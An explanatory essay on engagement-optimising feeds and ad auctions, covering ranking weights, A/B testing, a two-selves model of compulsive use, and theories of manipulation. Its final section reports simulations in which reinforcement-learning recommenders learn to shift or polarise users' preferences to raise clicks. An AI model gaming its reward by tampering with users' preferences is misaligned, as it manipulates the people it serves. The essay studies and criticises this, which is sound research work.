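# How Engagement-Optimising Recommendation and Advertising Systems Harm Consumers

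## What are engagement-optimising systems, and what counts as harm from them?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products each user of a service sees. Social networks, video apps, shops and music services run them, and one app may use separate systems for its main feed, suggested accounts, notifications and advertisements. Engagement is measured use of the service, such as time spent, clicks, likes, comments and return visits. Engagement optimisation means training or tuning a system to increase engagement. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of sixteen specialists from universities, civil society and industry, describes this as one of the most common ways to design a recommender.

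Twitter, now X, showed posts newest first until it introduced a ranked timeline in 2016. Advertising went through a similar change, from selling space on a page to selling a predicted response from a particular person. Critics of ranked feeds and targeted advertising argue that software tuned to increase use or purchases can leave people worse off even when it works as its makers intended.

### How a feed chooses what to show

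X publishes more about its feed than most companies do. In May 2026, it released its code with a description of the whole sequence behind the "For You" feed. Other large platforms use a similar sequence.

A big service holds billions of items, too many to examine closely before a page loads, so the software first uses a fast method to pick a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. X draws them from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts by other accounts that a machine-learning search finds. The search uses a pair of neural networks, which engineers call two towers. One converts the user's history into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. Training adjusts both networks until users' lists match well with those of posts they engaged with in the past. To measure the match, the software multiplies the two lists term by term and adds up the results.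 For example, if the first number tracks cooking and the second football, a user's list might be (0.9, 0.1). A recipe video at (0.8, 0.0) scores 0.72 and a match clip at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18, so the software picks the recipe as a candidate. Real lists are much longer, and their entries don't have such clear meanings.

Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts. On Facebook, a lightweight model reduces the posts from friends, groups and followed pages to about 500, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public summary updated in June 2026.

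Next, a heavier model estimates the probability that this user will take each of several actions on every remaining candidate. X's model covers fifteen actions. The company wants eleven of them, including liking, replying, reposting, watching a video and lingering on the post. It doesn't want the other four, which are pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. Meta says Facebook's feed uses more than 100 prediction models, and its *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) reports over 1,000 across Instagram. The main clues used for prediction are fairly simple. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) names two that often matter most: how often this user has engaged with similar items, and how often other users have engaged with this one.

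The software then has to turn many probabilities into one order. It multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that sets how much the action counts, and adds the products:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Unwelcome actions carry negative weights. This example uses three invented posts and a formula with three actions. In the first set of weights, a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a "not interested" −50. The second set is the same except that a reply counts 20.

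| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P("not interested") | Score, reply = 5 | Score, reply = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Bicycle repair guide | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Political provocation | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.020 | −0.44 | 1.06 |

The photo ranks first and the provocation last under the first set of weights, but the provocation ranks first under the second. The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both cases. The ranking changed because somebody at the company decided to give replies more weight.

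Such decisions happen often. X added its working weights to the public code in August 2026. Copying a post's link then counted forty times as much as a like, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an outside reader who uses an AI model to go through each release, found that a like was worth 0.708 points in December and a "not interested" was worth −55.72. The "not interested" weight had been −43.2 in August and had changed four times since. Each weight is multiplied by the probability of its action, so a 1% chance of a "not interested" takes about 0.56 points off a post's score, most of what a like would add if it were certain. The list of actions also changes. In October, Musk said X was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading (IBTimes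 UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026).

Few large feeds maximise engagement alone. Facebook also surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time" and trains models to predict the answers for other posts. Most platforms lower the rank of suspected spam. After scoring posts, a platform usually spreads out those by the same author so that they do not fill the screen, and it inserts its advertisements.

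The user then scrolls, and the service records what happens, including much that the user doesn't think of as feedback. The inputs Meta lists for Facebook include the average time a person spends on each post and how often they scrolled quickly past the same friend in the last seven days. The service uses the new records for further training. For Explore, the Instagram page of posts from strangers, Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes retraining as often as every hour.

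TikTok relies more on silent signals, such as whether someone finishes or skips a video, than services built around following friends do. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how TikTok's feed responds to these signals, using automated accounts on simulated phones. Some accounts searched for a topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) and watched 25 of the results. They then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. The researchers copied these viewing histories onto fresh accounts and had the new accounts behave differently from one another, so that any later difference in their feeds came from the behaviour. Skipping alone reduced how much of the topic TikTok showed. Pressing "Not Interested" usually reduced it more, though TikTok places that button inside the share menu or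 behind a long press.

The training data therefore come from posts that the previous version of the model selected for the feed, so they contain no record of whether anyone would have liked a post that nobody saw.

### How companies decide which changes to keep

The formula doesn't specify the weights, which are only some of the settings engineers can adjust. Explore has hundreds of settings, including how many candidates to take from each source. Companies choose settings mainly by A/B testing. A program randomly assigns users to two groups, gives one group the current version and the other the proposed change, and compares the groups' averages. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change.

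A test with enough users can detect very small differences. Suppose each group has a million people, the first averages 30.0 minutes a day and the second 30.3, and individuals vary around the average with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The standard error of the difference, meaning the gap that chance would typically produce, is 30 × √(2/1,000,000), or about 0.04 minutes. Users wouldn't notice a gain of 18 seconds a day, but it is about seven times the standard error, so the company can be practically certain that it is real. A few dozen such gains can add up to a different product.

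To decide which settings win a test on Explore, engineers choose one goal metric to raise and limit how far certain other metrics may fall. An optimisation program then tries combinations of settings on live users, using each result to choose the next trial. This sometimes takes more than a month. Meta describes the formula being tuned as "our approximation of the value that each media brings to a user", but the tuning trades off engagement metrics against one another. Treating engagement as a measure of value assumes that what people do shows what they want, which economists call revealed preference.

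In Cunningham's account, executives care most about long-run retention, which they measure by counting daily active users, and would give up many clicks to improve it. Teams nevertheless often receive short-term engagement targets, because those are easier to measure. Short-term engagement and retention can move in opposite directions. When YouTube switched in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising watch time, clicks fell at first and retention later rose. A company can detect such slow effects by exempting a group of users, called a holdout group, from changes for a long period. Twitter kept 1% of its users on a newest-first feed for years after 2016. Moehring and colleagues want the law to require holdouts of at least twelve months, with public results and an outside audit.

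Random assignment makes an A/B test very good evidence of what a change causes, but only for the quantities the company records. A change that adds ten minutes of use and some regret will pass if the company measures time but not regret.

### The advertising auction

Advertisements reach the same screen by another route. Each time a slot opens, the service holds an automatic auction among the advertisers whose chosen audience includes this user. The highest bid does not necessarily win. Instagram lists three ingredients of what it calls the total value score: the bid, the estimated action rate and the quality of the ad. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as visit a website or install an app, and the models that produce it may draw on what the person does outside Meta's own services. Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad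 Bidding?*, a guide for advertisers, writes the rule out:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

Meta's *Bidding overview*, which addresses developers, likewise describes combining the bid with the probability of the result into an "effective bid".

Suppose one advertiser offers $40 for a sale and the model estimates a 0.5% chance that this user will buy. Showing the ad once is worth 40 × 0.005 = $0.20. A second advertiser offers $10, but the model estimates a 3% chance of a sale, so showing that ad is worth 10 × 0.03 = $0.30. If the two ads have equal quality, the $10 bid wins. But if viewers keep hiding the second ad, or a model classifies its language as sensational, and the quality term takes off the equivalent of 15 cents, its total falls to $0.15 and the $40 bid wins. Google's auction for ads on other companies' websites similarly ranks them by bid, campaign goals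 and a quality score, according to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*.

The multiplication gives advertisers and platforms a shared interest in prediction. A model that predicts who is likely to act raises the value of every ad slot, even if nobody bids more. Meta (2026) reported that a new ad-ranking model, in use on Instagram since late 2025, raised conversions (the actions advertisers pay for, such as purchases and sign-ups) by 3% and clicks by 5% among the users it targeted. Better prediction helps swindlers find victims as well as honest shops find customers, and only the quality term in the formula distinguishes between them.

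### What users get, and how they can lose

These systems are useful. Most people's Facebook connections produce more than anyone could look through in one session, so some selection is necessary. Moehring and colleagues point out that the obvious alternative, showing the newest posts first, rewards whoever posts most often and so favours spammers. In the experiments Cunningham surveyed, users with engagement-ranked feeds were also typically 1% to 9% more active each day in the long run than users with unranked ones. Advertising pays for search, maps, video and messaging that billions of people use without a subscription, and predicted action rates help match ads to people's interests, so that a cyclist sees more ads for bicycle lights. Engaging material is also not bad in itself. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), which examines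 how a platform can misread its users, stresses that it would be wrong to treat all online content as addictive.

Harm has to be judged against a comparison, because a usage log looks the same whether someone enjoyed three hours of video in an evening or regretted it. A sensible test is whether the person is worse off, by their own considered judgement or on some measure such as health or money, than they would have been with a different design or without the service. Moehring and colleagues use a related idea, long-term user value, which they define by people's deliberative, forward-looking preferences rather than their impulses. Four kinds of harm to the individual matter most here. Polarisation, harassment and damage to public debate are also serious charges, but these harms fall largely on groups and need other evidence.

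Compulsive use is use that continues against the user's own considered wish to stop or cut down. Someone who keeps deleting an app and reinstalling it may therefore be a compulsive user, even if they spend far less time on it than a heavy user who is content with five hours a day. The harm can arise even when, as Moehring and colleagues put it, no particular item is objectionable. Compulsive use is also broader than clinical addiction, which requires a diagnosis.

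Deception makes a person believe something false, and in this setting it usually costs them money, as when an advertised shop does not exist or a free trial turns into a subscription. People can also lose money without being told anything false, for example when an app shows a truthful betting offer to someone who cannot stop betting. A purchase is therefore weaker evidence of benefit than it may seem. Moehring and colleagues class purchases as ambiguous signals because people buy on impulse.

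Lost time and reduced wellbeing are the hardest harms to see. The loss from an hour in a feed depends on what the person would have done instead, which might have been sleep or television. Wellbeing includes mood, life satisfaction and anxiety, which researchers mostly measure by asking people about them. Both harms can occur without compulsive use. A person can feel worse after using an app without wanting to use it less, and can waste an hour without feeling worse. Averages can also mislead, because a small mean effect could reflect a large effect on a few people and none on most.

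### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

The remaining harm is manipulation, which is influence that exploits a person's weaknesses, often without their noticing, instead of giving them reasons or information. Philosophers disagree about nearly every part of this definition. The disagreement matters in practice because all advertising tries to change what people do, but few people would call all of it manipulation.

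In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. A persuader offers you an argument, a price or a promise and leaves you to weigh it. A coercer openly takes away your acceptable alternatives, so you know why you complied. A manipulator bypasses your deliberation by finding a weakness in how you decide and exploiting it without your noticing, so you take the resulting choice for entirely your own. This wrongs you by injuring your autonomy, even if you end up no poorer. The three philosophers worry particularly about digital services, because data about behaviour can reveal an individual's weaknesses, software can exploit them at the right moment, and people stop noticing an interface they use every day.

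In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), Michael Klenk argues that manipulation need not be secret. The target of a guilt trip often sees what the other person is doing and gives in anyway, and most of us would still call it manipulation. Klenk thinks manipulators share a kind of carelessness. They want a certain response and pick whatever method will produce it, without caring whether the method shows the other person a reason to respond that way. Persuaders do care about this, even when they are also trying to sell something.

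Suppose a betting company's model infers that a customer bets most heavily late at night after a run of losses, and the app sends him a bonus offer at one in the morning. He doesn't know why it came then. The hidden-influence account and Klenk's account both condemn this. If the company printed on the offer, "You are receiving this because you tend to bet more after losing," much of the hidden-influence objection would no longer apply, although its defenders could reply that knowing about a pressure is different from grasping, at one in the morning, how it is working on you. Klenk's objection would still apply in full. An endless feed is a milder example, since almost everybody who uses one knows that it is built to keep them scrolling.

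Klenk's account has the opposite problem, because it seems to count too much as manipulation. Suppose a driver sees a truthful ad for winter tyres in November because an auction system predicted a sale. The ad openly gives good reasons to buy, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum can call it ordinary persuasion. But if the people who built the auction never cared whether the winning ads inform anybody, Klenk's test seems to classify the tyre ad as manipulation, along with a great deal of harmless commerce. A defender could answer that the tyre company cared, or that using a quality score in the auction is a form of care, which shifts the argument to how much the score affects which ads win.

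The evidence an investigator should look for also depends on which account they choose. Showing hidden influence requires finding out what users understood about the pressure on them, while evidence of carelessness would be in the company's weights, its goal metrics and its records of what staff checked before they shipped a change.

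## Why can more engagement leave a user worse off?

People often keep doing something after they have stopped wanting to. Companies that infer what people want from what they do will then misjudge it, even if nobody there means to exploit anyone. Kleinberg and colleagues built a small mathematical model of this, in which longer use sometimes goes with more benefit to the user and sometimes with less.

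### A user in two minds

In the model, a user opens an app and sees items, such as videos, one after another. Two parts of the same person decide whether to go on. The impulsive self reacts to the item just seen and, with probability p, takes the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content, as with potato crisps. The considered self looks ahead, but it can stop only when the impulsive self doesn't take the next item automatically. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability q. Items are worth v to it on average while it is interested, and nothing once it has had enough. The time spent on each item would be worth W if used for something else, such as sleeping or seeing friends.

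The model counts only the considered self's benefit as the user's utility. A session has two parts.

During the first part, the considered self wants to continue, so the user continues no matter which self is in charge. The user always sees one item, then a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), and each brings a net gain of v − W.

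The second part starts when the considered self has had enough. The impulsive self takes one unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) items. Each of them costs W and brings nothing. Putting the parts together gives:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The considered self also decides whether to open the app, taking its own weakness into account. If expected utility is negative, the user stays away, and engagement and utility are both zero.

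Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8. The wanted part of the session then lasts five items and is worth 5. If p = 0, the session ends there, so utility and length are both 5. At p = 0.5, the user watches one unwanted item on average, which lowers utility to 4 and raises length to 6. At p = 0.8, the user watches four unwanted items on average, so utility is 1 and length is 9. At p = 5/6, utility is 0 and length is 10. If the content becomes any more moreish, meaning p rises further, the user stops coming and session length falls to 0.

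The longest sessions therefore occur when the user gains nothing from having the app. Kleinberg and colleagues link this to a familiar pattern on social media, where very heavy users suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

On average, this imaginary user never ends up worse off than with no app, because they wouldn't open an app they expected to make them worse off. They lose only in comparison with a less moreish version of the same app. But this protects them only if they know their own p. Someone who thinks p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9 expects a utility of 4 and gets 5 − 9 = −4. Real people do seem to misjudge themselves in this way. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) found that social media users were partly unaware of their self-control problems. The model also leaves out habit, since what the user watches today doesn't change what they will want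 tomorrow.

### Why a well-meaning platform can get this wrong

A company can lengthen sessions by making its content more moreish or by finding content that holds the considered self's interest for longer. The table compares these two approaches, still with W = 1 and v = 2. On the left, p rises while q stays at 0.8, and on the right, q rises while p stays at 0.

| Session length | p (with q = 0.8) | Utility | q (with p = 0) | Utility |
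|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.89 | 9 |
| 10 | 5/6 | 0 | 0.90 | 10 |

An engineer who sees only session length sees the same improvement in both cases, and more detailed records of length wouldn't help tell them apart. The length formula is symmetric in p and q, so swapping their values doesn't change the average session length. It doesn't change the distribution of lengths either. With v = 4, for example, sessions average six items whether p = 0.5 and q = 0.8 or p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, but the user's utility is 14 in the first case and 2 in the second.

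A profit motive could widen the gap between what keeps users engaged and what makes them happy, but removing that motive wouldn't close it. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy, but which maximises session length because it can't observe happiness. They compare it to a party host who kindly refills an empty bowl of crisps when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away. A browser plug-in that reordered a feed on the user's behalf would make the same mistake if it learned only from clicks and viewing time.

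Retention is a better guide than session length, because in the model the considered self decides whether to come back, but it may not fall until users are already worse off. Take two users with v = 2 and q = 0.8, one with W = 1 and the other with better things to do, at W = 1.5. When p = 0, both visit for five items, and their utilities are 5 and 2.5. Raising p to 0.5 cuts those utilities to 4 and 1, yet both users stay and their sessions get longer. The second user quits only when p passes 0.625. At p = 0.8, only the first user still visits, so the average session has risen from five items to nine, while total use has dropped from ten items to nine. A team with a target for average session length would see this as success, while a team that counted users would see a problem only after both users had become worse off.

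Notifications and shared clips weaken the signal further. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a video embedded on another site reaches people who never decided to visit the platform, so the fact that they watched it is weak evidence of what they want on reflection.

Engagement and benefit can also diverge without an impulsive self, because content can hold people longer by taking longer to give them what they came for. If a company cuts a short repair tutorial into a long series, q might rise from 0.8 to 0.9 while v falls from 2 to 1.3. Sessions then double from five items to ten, and utility drops from 5 to 3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more moreish than the best content, or longer-lasting and less valuable per item.

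Users might try to correct the platform by refusing tempting items. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, a 2025 paper, models this strategy with a considered self that chooses whether to engage, an impulsive self that determines for how long, and an algorithm that learns from the result. If tempting content holds a user for ten minutes and the content they would rather see holds them for four, the algorithm will keep choosing tempting content until they refuse it more than 60% of the time. With each refusal, they also give up whatever enjoyment the tempting item would have brought.

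### When engagement and benefit rise together

Longer use is often a good sign. Suppose a company improves its content so that q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and v from 2 to 2.1, with p still at 0. Sessions then lengthen from five items to ten, and utility rises from 5 to 11. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best available result if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

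Moreishness can also come with real enjoyment, as in a good thriller. Suppose v equals 2 + p, so that more gripping videos are also better ones, while W stays at 1 and q at 0.8. Utility rises with p at first, from 5 to about 6.5 when p is 0.55 and the session lasts a little over six items. It then falls, reaching zero if the platform pushes sessions to about 14.5 items. Managers who ran early experiments on such a service would see engagement and satisfaction rise together, and might reasonably conclude that they always will.

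An experiment at Netflix may be a real case of the benign kind. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes how a better recommender replaced some hugely popular titles with less famous ones that suited the individual viewer. Engagement rose, and the gain held steady or grew over the trial. Better matching is a natural explanation, but the experiment measured viewing hours, plays, days with at least one play and the number of different titles, not whether people were glad they watched.

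Estimates in money have a similar weakness. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, a 2026 paper that reviews this literature, Donnelly and colleagues found in a large field experiment that personalised rankings gave consumers substantial gains over a bestseller list, though some gained much more than others. The gains were measured as consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay. Economists usually infer this surplus from people's choices, which means assuming that those choices reveal what is good for them.

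### The case for trusting choices

Economists have reasons to prefer evidence from what people choose over what they say they want. Choosing means giving something up, if only time, whereas people answering a survey give up nothing and may describe what they think a sensible person would want. Many people who say they want more documentaries don't watch the ones they have. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend a strict version of this view. According to a summary on the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), they argue that economic data can at best reveal what a person wants or has chosen, and they reject using psychology or neuroscience to set new standards of welfare, such as happiness.

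Another objection is that Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, criticises this common approach in behavioural economics, in which analysts treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. The approach assumes that each person has a coherent rational agent inside, and psychology gives little reason to believe this. Perhaps a user's plan to stop at ten o'clock has no more authority than his choice to carry on at eleven because he is enjoying himself.

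*Quantity Limits on Addictive Goods*, a 2024 paper, raises the question of whether the satisfaction of giving in to temptation should count as part of wellbeing. The model assumes it does not, and its numbers depend heavily on that assumption. If each unwanted item instead gave pleasure worth 0.6, the four of them at p = 0.8 would lower utility by 1.6 rather than 4, leaving it at 3.4 instead of 1. If the pleasure were worth as much as the time, more engagement would do no harm.

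Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, went further and argued that even strong addictions usually follow from a consistent, forward-looking plan. They give each person a stock of "consumption capital", which grows with use and fades with time:

change in stock = current consumption − depreciation rate × stock

A good is potentially addictive if consuming more of it now makes a person consume more later. With harmful addictions, greater past consumption makes people worse off at any given level of current use, but makes the next unit worth more to them. A rational person foresees these effects and takes them into account when deciding how much to consume. Becker and Murphy include television among the things people get addicted to, so their theory could easily extend to a feed. On their theory, somebody who scrolls for three hours has already considered that they will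 want to scroll more tomorrow and judged the evening worth it.

They also answered the obvious objections. Many addicts are miserable, but on this theory the misery often comes first, from a divorce or a lost job, and taking away the addictive good would make them more miserable still. The theory treats smokers who say they want to quit but can't like single people who say they want to marry but can't. Both will do it when they find a way whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The theory also explains sudden quitting. When present and future use strongly reinforce each other, the best plan is either to consume a lot or to stop completely, so rational people end strong addictions abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues also predict abrupt quitting, for a different reason, so we can't use deleted accounts to determine which theory is right.

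Becker and Murphy proposed a test based on prices. If the government announces a future tax on cigarettes, a forward-looking smoker will cut down immediately, because smoking today strengthens a habit that is about to become more expensive. A smoker who ignores the future won't cut down until the price rises. Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, examined cigarette taxes that American states had passed but not yet put into effect, and found that consumption fell in advance.

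Rational addiction theory predicts this early fall, but Gruber and Koszegi showed that it still does after changing one assumption, so that smokers have inconsistent preferences and later won't want to follow the plans they make now. The price test therefore rules out the idea that smokers ignore the future, but it can't distinguish consistent planners from people who foresee their own lapses. This matters for policy because Gruber and Koszegi estimated that the best tax would be at least a dollar a pack higher with inconsistent preferences, since it would then also protect smokers from themselves.

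Self-imposed limits are a better test of rational addiction. People who expect to stick to their plans have no reason to restrict their future options, but people who expect to give in to temptation do. Allcott and colleagues found that letting people set limits on their future screen time substantially reduced their use, which is hard to reconcile with pure rational addiction. Becker and Murphy might answer that these people are trying out ways to make quitting less painful, as they say of smokers who attend clinics. That answer would be less plausible if the limit only removed options and didn't make withdrawal easier.

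Unexpected pauses could also test the two-selves account. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a suggested break should hardly affect someone who still wants to watch, but should help someone stop if only impulse is keeping them there. If many users leave at randomly timed pauses and are later glad they did, that supports the account. If they come straight back, their choices look more like real preferences.

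### What people choose and what they say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) also compares engagement directly with stated preference, meaning what people say they want when asked. In February 2023, the researchers studied 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the two sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it on Twitter.

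Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the service. In the audit, users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest ones, which on a bell curve is a move from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. They rated ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political ones. The ranked tweets also made readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and happier, by 0.12.

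The extra time users spent on the posts the ranking chose greatly overstated how much they preferred them, though users did not, on the whole, dislike those posts. The audit covers early 2023, when Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of engagement, and X has changed its ranking since. The participants came from an online work site and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. The algorithm also influenced the newest-first feed, because people choose whom to follow partly from what a ranked feed has shown them.

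In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same types, according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them significantly more.

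The study can't show how common gaps between coins and behaviour are, because the final sample was only 20 people and the researchers deliberately excluded anyone without such a gap. The recruitment figures suggest that 34 of the 38 people who reached that stage had one, but the threshold was low, since people qualified if they engaged with low-quality news after giving that category no more than one coin. The researchers also judged quality by outside ratings of the news source, not by participants' opinions of the posts.

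In interviews, the 20 participants then built a news feed for one of three fictional young people and compared it with the same posts ranked by total engagement. They found the feeds they built more satisfying and chose more trustworthy sources. This is weak evidence about what they would enjoy themselves, because they were choosing for someone else, had just made one of the two feeds, and were comparing it with a ranking that was not personalised.

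In both studies, people judged individual posts, which gives evidence about v, the value of an item. Neither study measured p. A person could sincerely want every tweet in a feed and still wish they had stopped after twenty, so a small gap in ratings doesn't rule out a large loss from moreishness.

Stated preferences are also hard to measure. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like. An AI system then interviewed roughly half of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they wanted in a post. The others received better instructions and wrote a second description. The researchers built a feed from each description, using posts from the social network Bluesky, and showed participants their two feeds side by side.

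Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the interview-built feed, 29% preferred the baseline and 23% had no preference. The baseline feed was built from the person's own first description, so the result doesn't establish whether people prefer such feeds to engagement-ranked ones. It shows that a first answer to "what do you want to see?" can be a poor guide. Better written instructions made little difference, with 33% preferring the second feed and 28% the first. The interviews also seem to have made people harder to please, because those interviewed rated even their baseline posts lower than the other group did. Some preferred the baseline because the interview-built feed was too narrow and repetitive.

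People's viewing can match their stated preferences more closely when their feed contains more of what they asked for. In *Compass*, a 2026 study, some participants could reflect on their preferences while scrolling, and others had to set them without prompts in the feed. Content that people had asked to see more of made up 49% of the first group's feeds and 59% of its viewing time, compared with 20% and 21% in the second group. Much of the difference in viewing time reflects what was on the screen, but the first group evidently didn't skip what they had asked for.

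## Can a recommender change what its users want?

People's tastes respond to what they see, although the two-selves model treated tastes as fixed. Someone who watches a few chess videos may come to like chess. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed them. Many such shifts are welcome, and every recommender causes some, as libraries and newspapers do. AI researchers worry specifically that a system trained to raise future engagement might do so by making people more predictable or easier to keep engaged, even if nobody at the company asked for that.

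### Why it matters how far ahead a system looks

Suppose a program picks 100 posts for a user who clicks on 30% of gardening posts. At first she clicks on only 20% of celebrity gossip posts, but each one she sees raises that figure by one percentage point, up to 60%. A program that always picks the post she is most likely to click on next will show her gardening every time and collect about 30 clicks. A program that maximises total clicks will show her gossip every time. It does worse over the first ten posts but finishes with about 52 clicks, because seeing gossip has made her like it more.

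Engineers set how far ahead a system looks with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward from the next recommendation, r₂ the reward from the one after, and so on. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to maximise a sum of this kind. Training gives credit for changing the user if γ is close to 1, but not if γ is 0, because then only the next click counts.

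A short-sighted system can still change what people want. If the user had started at 31% for gossip, the program that looks only one click ahead would have shown her gossip too, and her taste for it would have grown just as much. But a short-sighted system won't give up clicks now in order to change her tastes.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that this protection can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for an algorithm changing the data it will later receive. A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its readers, but also by changing what they like or driving away those who are hard to predict. They call the incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learning method can't pick it up.

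They tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point now and raises it by a whole point in the next round, so a program that considers only its immediate reward should never cooperate. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never did. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these programs cooperated, although each was still learning only from its immediate reward. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so the replacement step favoured them. Q-learning, a common learning method, sometimes led to cooperation even without that step.

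Companies arguably also have a selection step. If engineers train a model on next clicks but keep whichever version retains the most users over several months, a version that happens to make people easier to retain will tend to be kept. This would probably produce smaller effects than training, because choosing among a few dozen versions is a much weaker search.

### What the simulations did

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. They assumed that seeing an article on a topic always increases a reader's interest in it, and that readers who like the top article visit more often. A small neural network learned to predict clicks. Adding the selection step made its predictions improve faster and readers' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only with networks that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that less accurate recommenders can't benefit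 from changing readers' interests. One remedy was to move the programs between separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not on the news site.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared short-sighted and far-sighted recommenders. Their simulated users gradually adopted tastes that the feed made easy to satisfy, a rule the researchers adapted from economics. Users with some tastes also chose less randomly, which made them more valuable to the recommender. The researchers scored each recommender's choices against users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed on a random feed.

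| Recommender | Engagement under current tastes | Scored by starting tastes | Scored by random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system got the most engagement, but it ended up serving items that users would not have valued at all to begin with. The one-step system pushed users the same way, but less strongly. The penalty largely fixed the problem, but it reduced the far-sighted system's engagement by about 30%, which a company might not accept.

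Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to estimate users' tastes from their past choices alone, and it predicted the effects of a new recommender well enough to rank the options correctly. In principle, a company could check for shifts in taste before launch, but it would still have to decide which shifts are bad. A random feed is a rough approximation of how someone's tastes would have developed naturally, and a person who discovers jazz through a recommender has moved away from that baseline without being harmed.

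*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a precise test for this behaviour. A system exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. In the paper's simulation, a program made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five kinds of user. A "strong left" user, for example, clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The simulation assumed, based on some studies of social media, that seeing posts from the opposing side makes people more committed to their own.

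The program learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session working out a user's politics. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. It then showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It exploited every kind of user except the centrist. This tactic could increase total clicks. For example, if seven right-wing posts raised a strong-left user's click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to the simulation's ceiling of 75%, the program would lose about two clicks on those seven posts and gain about five over the next fifteen.

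These simulations show that ordinary training methods can find strategies that change what users want, when such strategies exist. None of them is evidence about how real people change. Krueger and colleagues say that they built the shifts into their simulated news site, Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on the incentive to change users' preferences, and Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation into their simulation.

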